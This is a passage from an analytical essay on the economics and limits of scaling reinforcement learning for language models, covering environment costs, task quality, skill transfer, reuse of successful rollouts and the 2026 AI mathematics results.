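A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000 to build, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000, according to Barber and Denain. Individual tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000. They cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. At those prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, ignoring the cost of the environments. By one estimate, the compute for training on a task costs about $2,400, so training on all of them would cost another $1.2 billion to $12 billion.

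Money may therefore be less of a constraint than quality. Interviewees said that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. Contractors may use language models to write the tasks without saying so. One laboratory researcher said that many environments are useless because their builders had AI build buggy websites. Training on a cheap, faulty task can waste compute worth more than the task's price.

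A task that the model never solves may be impossible. Developers can check by having a second person try it without seeing the answer, but this check stops working once tasks are too hard for people.

Formal mathematics largely avoids this problem, because a proof checker can verify work that no person could have done. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated 100 million more through RL. It became the first program to earn a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton also warn that an improving model soon outgrows any fixed method of generating data, so its tasks have to keep getting harder.

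Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What are we scaling?*, sees a contradiction between how laboratories train models and the idea that AI is close to learning as people do. Whole companies now build environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. If AI were close to human-like learning, he argues, models would soon pick up such skills on the job. This objection applies mainly to forecasts that human-like learning is near. A model could still improve for a long time by training on one skill after another, as long as someone kept supplying the tasks.

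### Transfer to other work

There is little evidence on whether skills learned through RL transfer to other tasks, and people draw opposite conclusions from it. Ord points to DeepMind's early game-playing agents. Training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another, and an agent with superhuman skill at Go couldn't play tic-tac-toe. He suspects that RL deepens models' skill in the subjects developers choose, while pre-training also taught them thousands of things nobody had in mind. If so, higher scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks are a weaker sign of a model's other abilities than they used to be.

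One startup founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to produce but transfer less well to other skills. Gains were also narrow in several experiments described earlier. For example, in Wen and colleagues' test, RL on mathematics did not improve performance on a problem set with a lot of physics.

Dwarkesh Patel cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained on short inputs may perform worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a sign that practice on short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long tasks, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. Keeping track of a long text is also a different skill from planning a long project.

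Millidge takes the other side in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a discussion hosted by Patel, where he says that RL already generalises in practice. He thinks a lasting gap between training environments and real work is possible but unlikely. Yuan and colleagues' experiment partly supports him. Practice at combining string functions doubled accuracy on Countdown, but only in a model that already knew the basics of the game.

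Millidge also questions the comparison with pre-training. He thinks pre-training doesn't generalise far either, and only seems to because the text covers so many subjects. If he is right, RL on enough different tasks could look just as general. The disagreement is then partly about how many environments would be enough, which Patel calls an "open empirical question".

Uneven transfer to other tasks would limit the benefits of RL even if the trained skills improved forever. In the same discussion, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that a model that writes far more code than a person still doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive, because other parts of the work are bottlenecks. If AI eliminated 80% of the time a job takes, the job would go only 5 times as fast. A 100-fold speed-up would require eliminating 99% of the time.

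### Putting results into the next model

Even if every RL run levels off, its products can improve the model that starts the next one:

1. RL raises a model's success rate on difficult tasks.
2. The trained model makes many attempts at them, and a program keeps the correct ones.
3. Developers add these solutions to the pre-training or mid-training data of a new model.
4. The new model starts with a higher success rate, so RL can begin with harder tasks.

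The third step turns scarce rewards into plentiful training data. When a model needs 1,000 attempts to find a solution, only one of the 1,000 rewards marks a success. Once the solution is written down, the next model can learn from every token of it, as it does from a textbook.

Barber and Denain confirm that developers already use successful rollouts in mid-training, although they still use environments mainly for RL. Companies that sell environments often don't know how the laboratories use them, so the scale of this reuse is unclear. ScaleRL's results suggest that reusing rollouts this way could raise the ceiling on RL performance, since a better starting model levelled off at a higher score under the same recipe.

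A series of runs can still have a limit. If each round adds 10 points to a capability index, the total grows forever, but if each round adds half as much as the one before (10, 5, 2.5 and so on), the total never passes 20. Faults can also accumulate, because answers that the grader wrongly accepted, or that reached the right result by bad reasoning, would become training examples for the next model. RL also tends to reduce the variety of a model's answers, so a new model trained mostly on them might find fewer unusual solutions. Mixing in other data and checking the reasoning would reduce these risks.

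### The price of further progress

Ord expects RL to become too expensive to keep scaling, because matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute takes about 10,000 times the RL compute. In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast, and that there is little data on how RL scales.

For the largest model in Tan and colleagues' study, ten times the RL compute cut the error rate by 23%. If the error per step fell at the same rate, halving it, which would roughly double the length of the tasks the model could complete, would take about 440 times the compute. Doubling the length twice would take about 190,000 times the compute, and nobody could afford to continue at that rate for long.

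But models have improved much faster than that. Ord cites METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months, while total training compute grew only about fourfold a year. Most of the difference must have come from better base models, better training recipes, and models learning to catch their own mistakes. Epoch AI estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year. If that continues, the equivalent of a 440-fold increase in compute will be affordable at today's price in about 3.4 years. Whether progress stays affordable therefore depends more on how long methods keep improving than on the slope of any one RL curve.

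### What the mathematics results of 2026 show

Mathematics fits the premises unusually well, since attempts are easy to repeat and a program can check a formal proof. The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers with AI-created solutions to problems across mathematics. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) counts 372 problems that the papers solve or make progress on. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt.

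These results show that human knowledge does not limit what a model can produce. They also support the first premise. The model made progress on about 9% of the problems, and if even a third of those were full solutions, its average success rate on open research problems would be about 3%, roughly the minimum that builders of environments look for. The model may still have no chance of solving many of the problems, but open problems may now be usable as RL tasks. About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), so a program could supply the reward for many of these problems.

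It is much less clear how much RL contributed, because the laboratories haven't published that. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same pre-training loss, so Lorica can credit much of o3's higher capability score to RL. That comparison isn't possible for the mathematics results, because the model that OpenAI links to its first major results had a much lower pre-training loss than o3. Better pre-training could explain part of the gain.

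Inference compute is another possible explanation, since a model can search for a very long time on a single prompt. A better base model might have found some of the same proofs without RL, given enough attempts and a proof checker. Testing this would require giving the base model the same problems, checker and compute budget as the finished model. Even if the finished model did clearly better, the test would not show how far RL can raise capability in business or politics, where nobody can rerun an attempt thousands of times.
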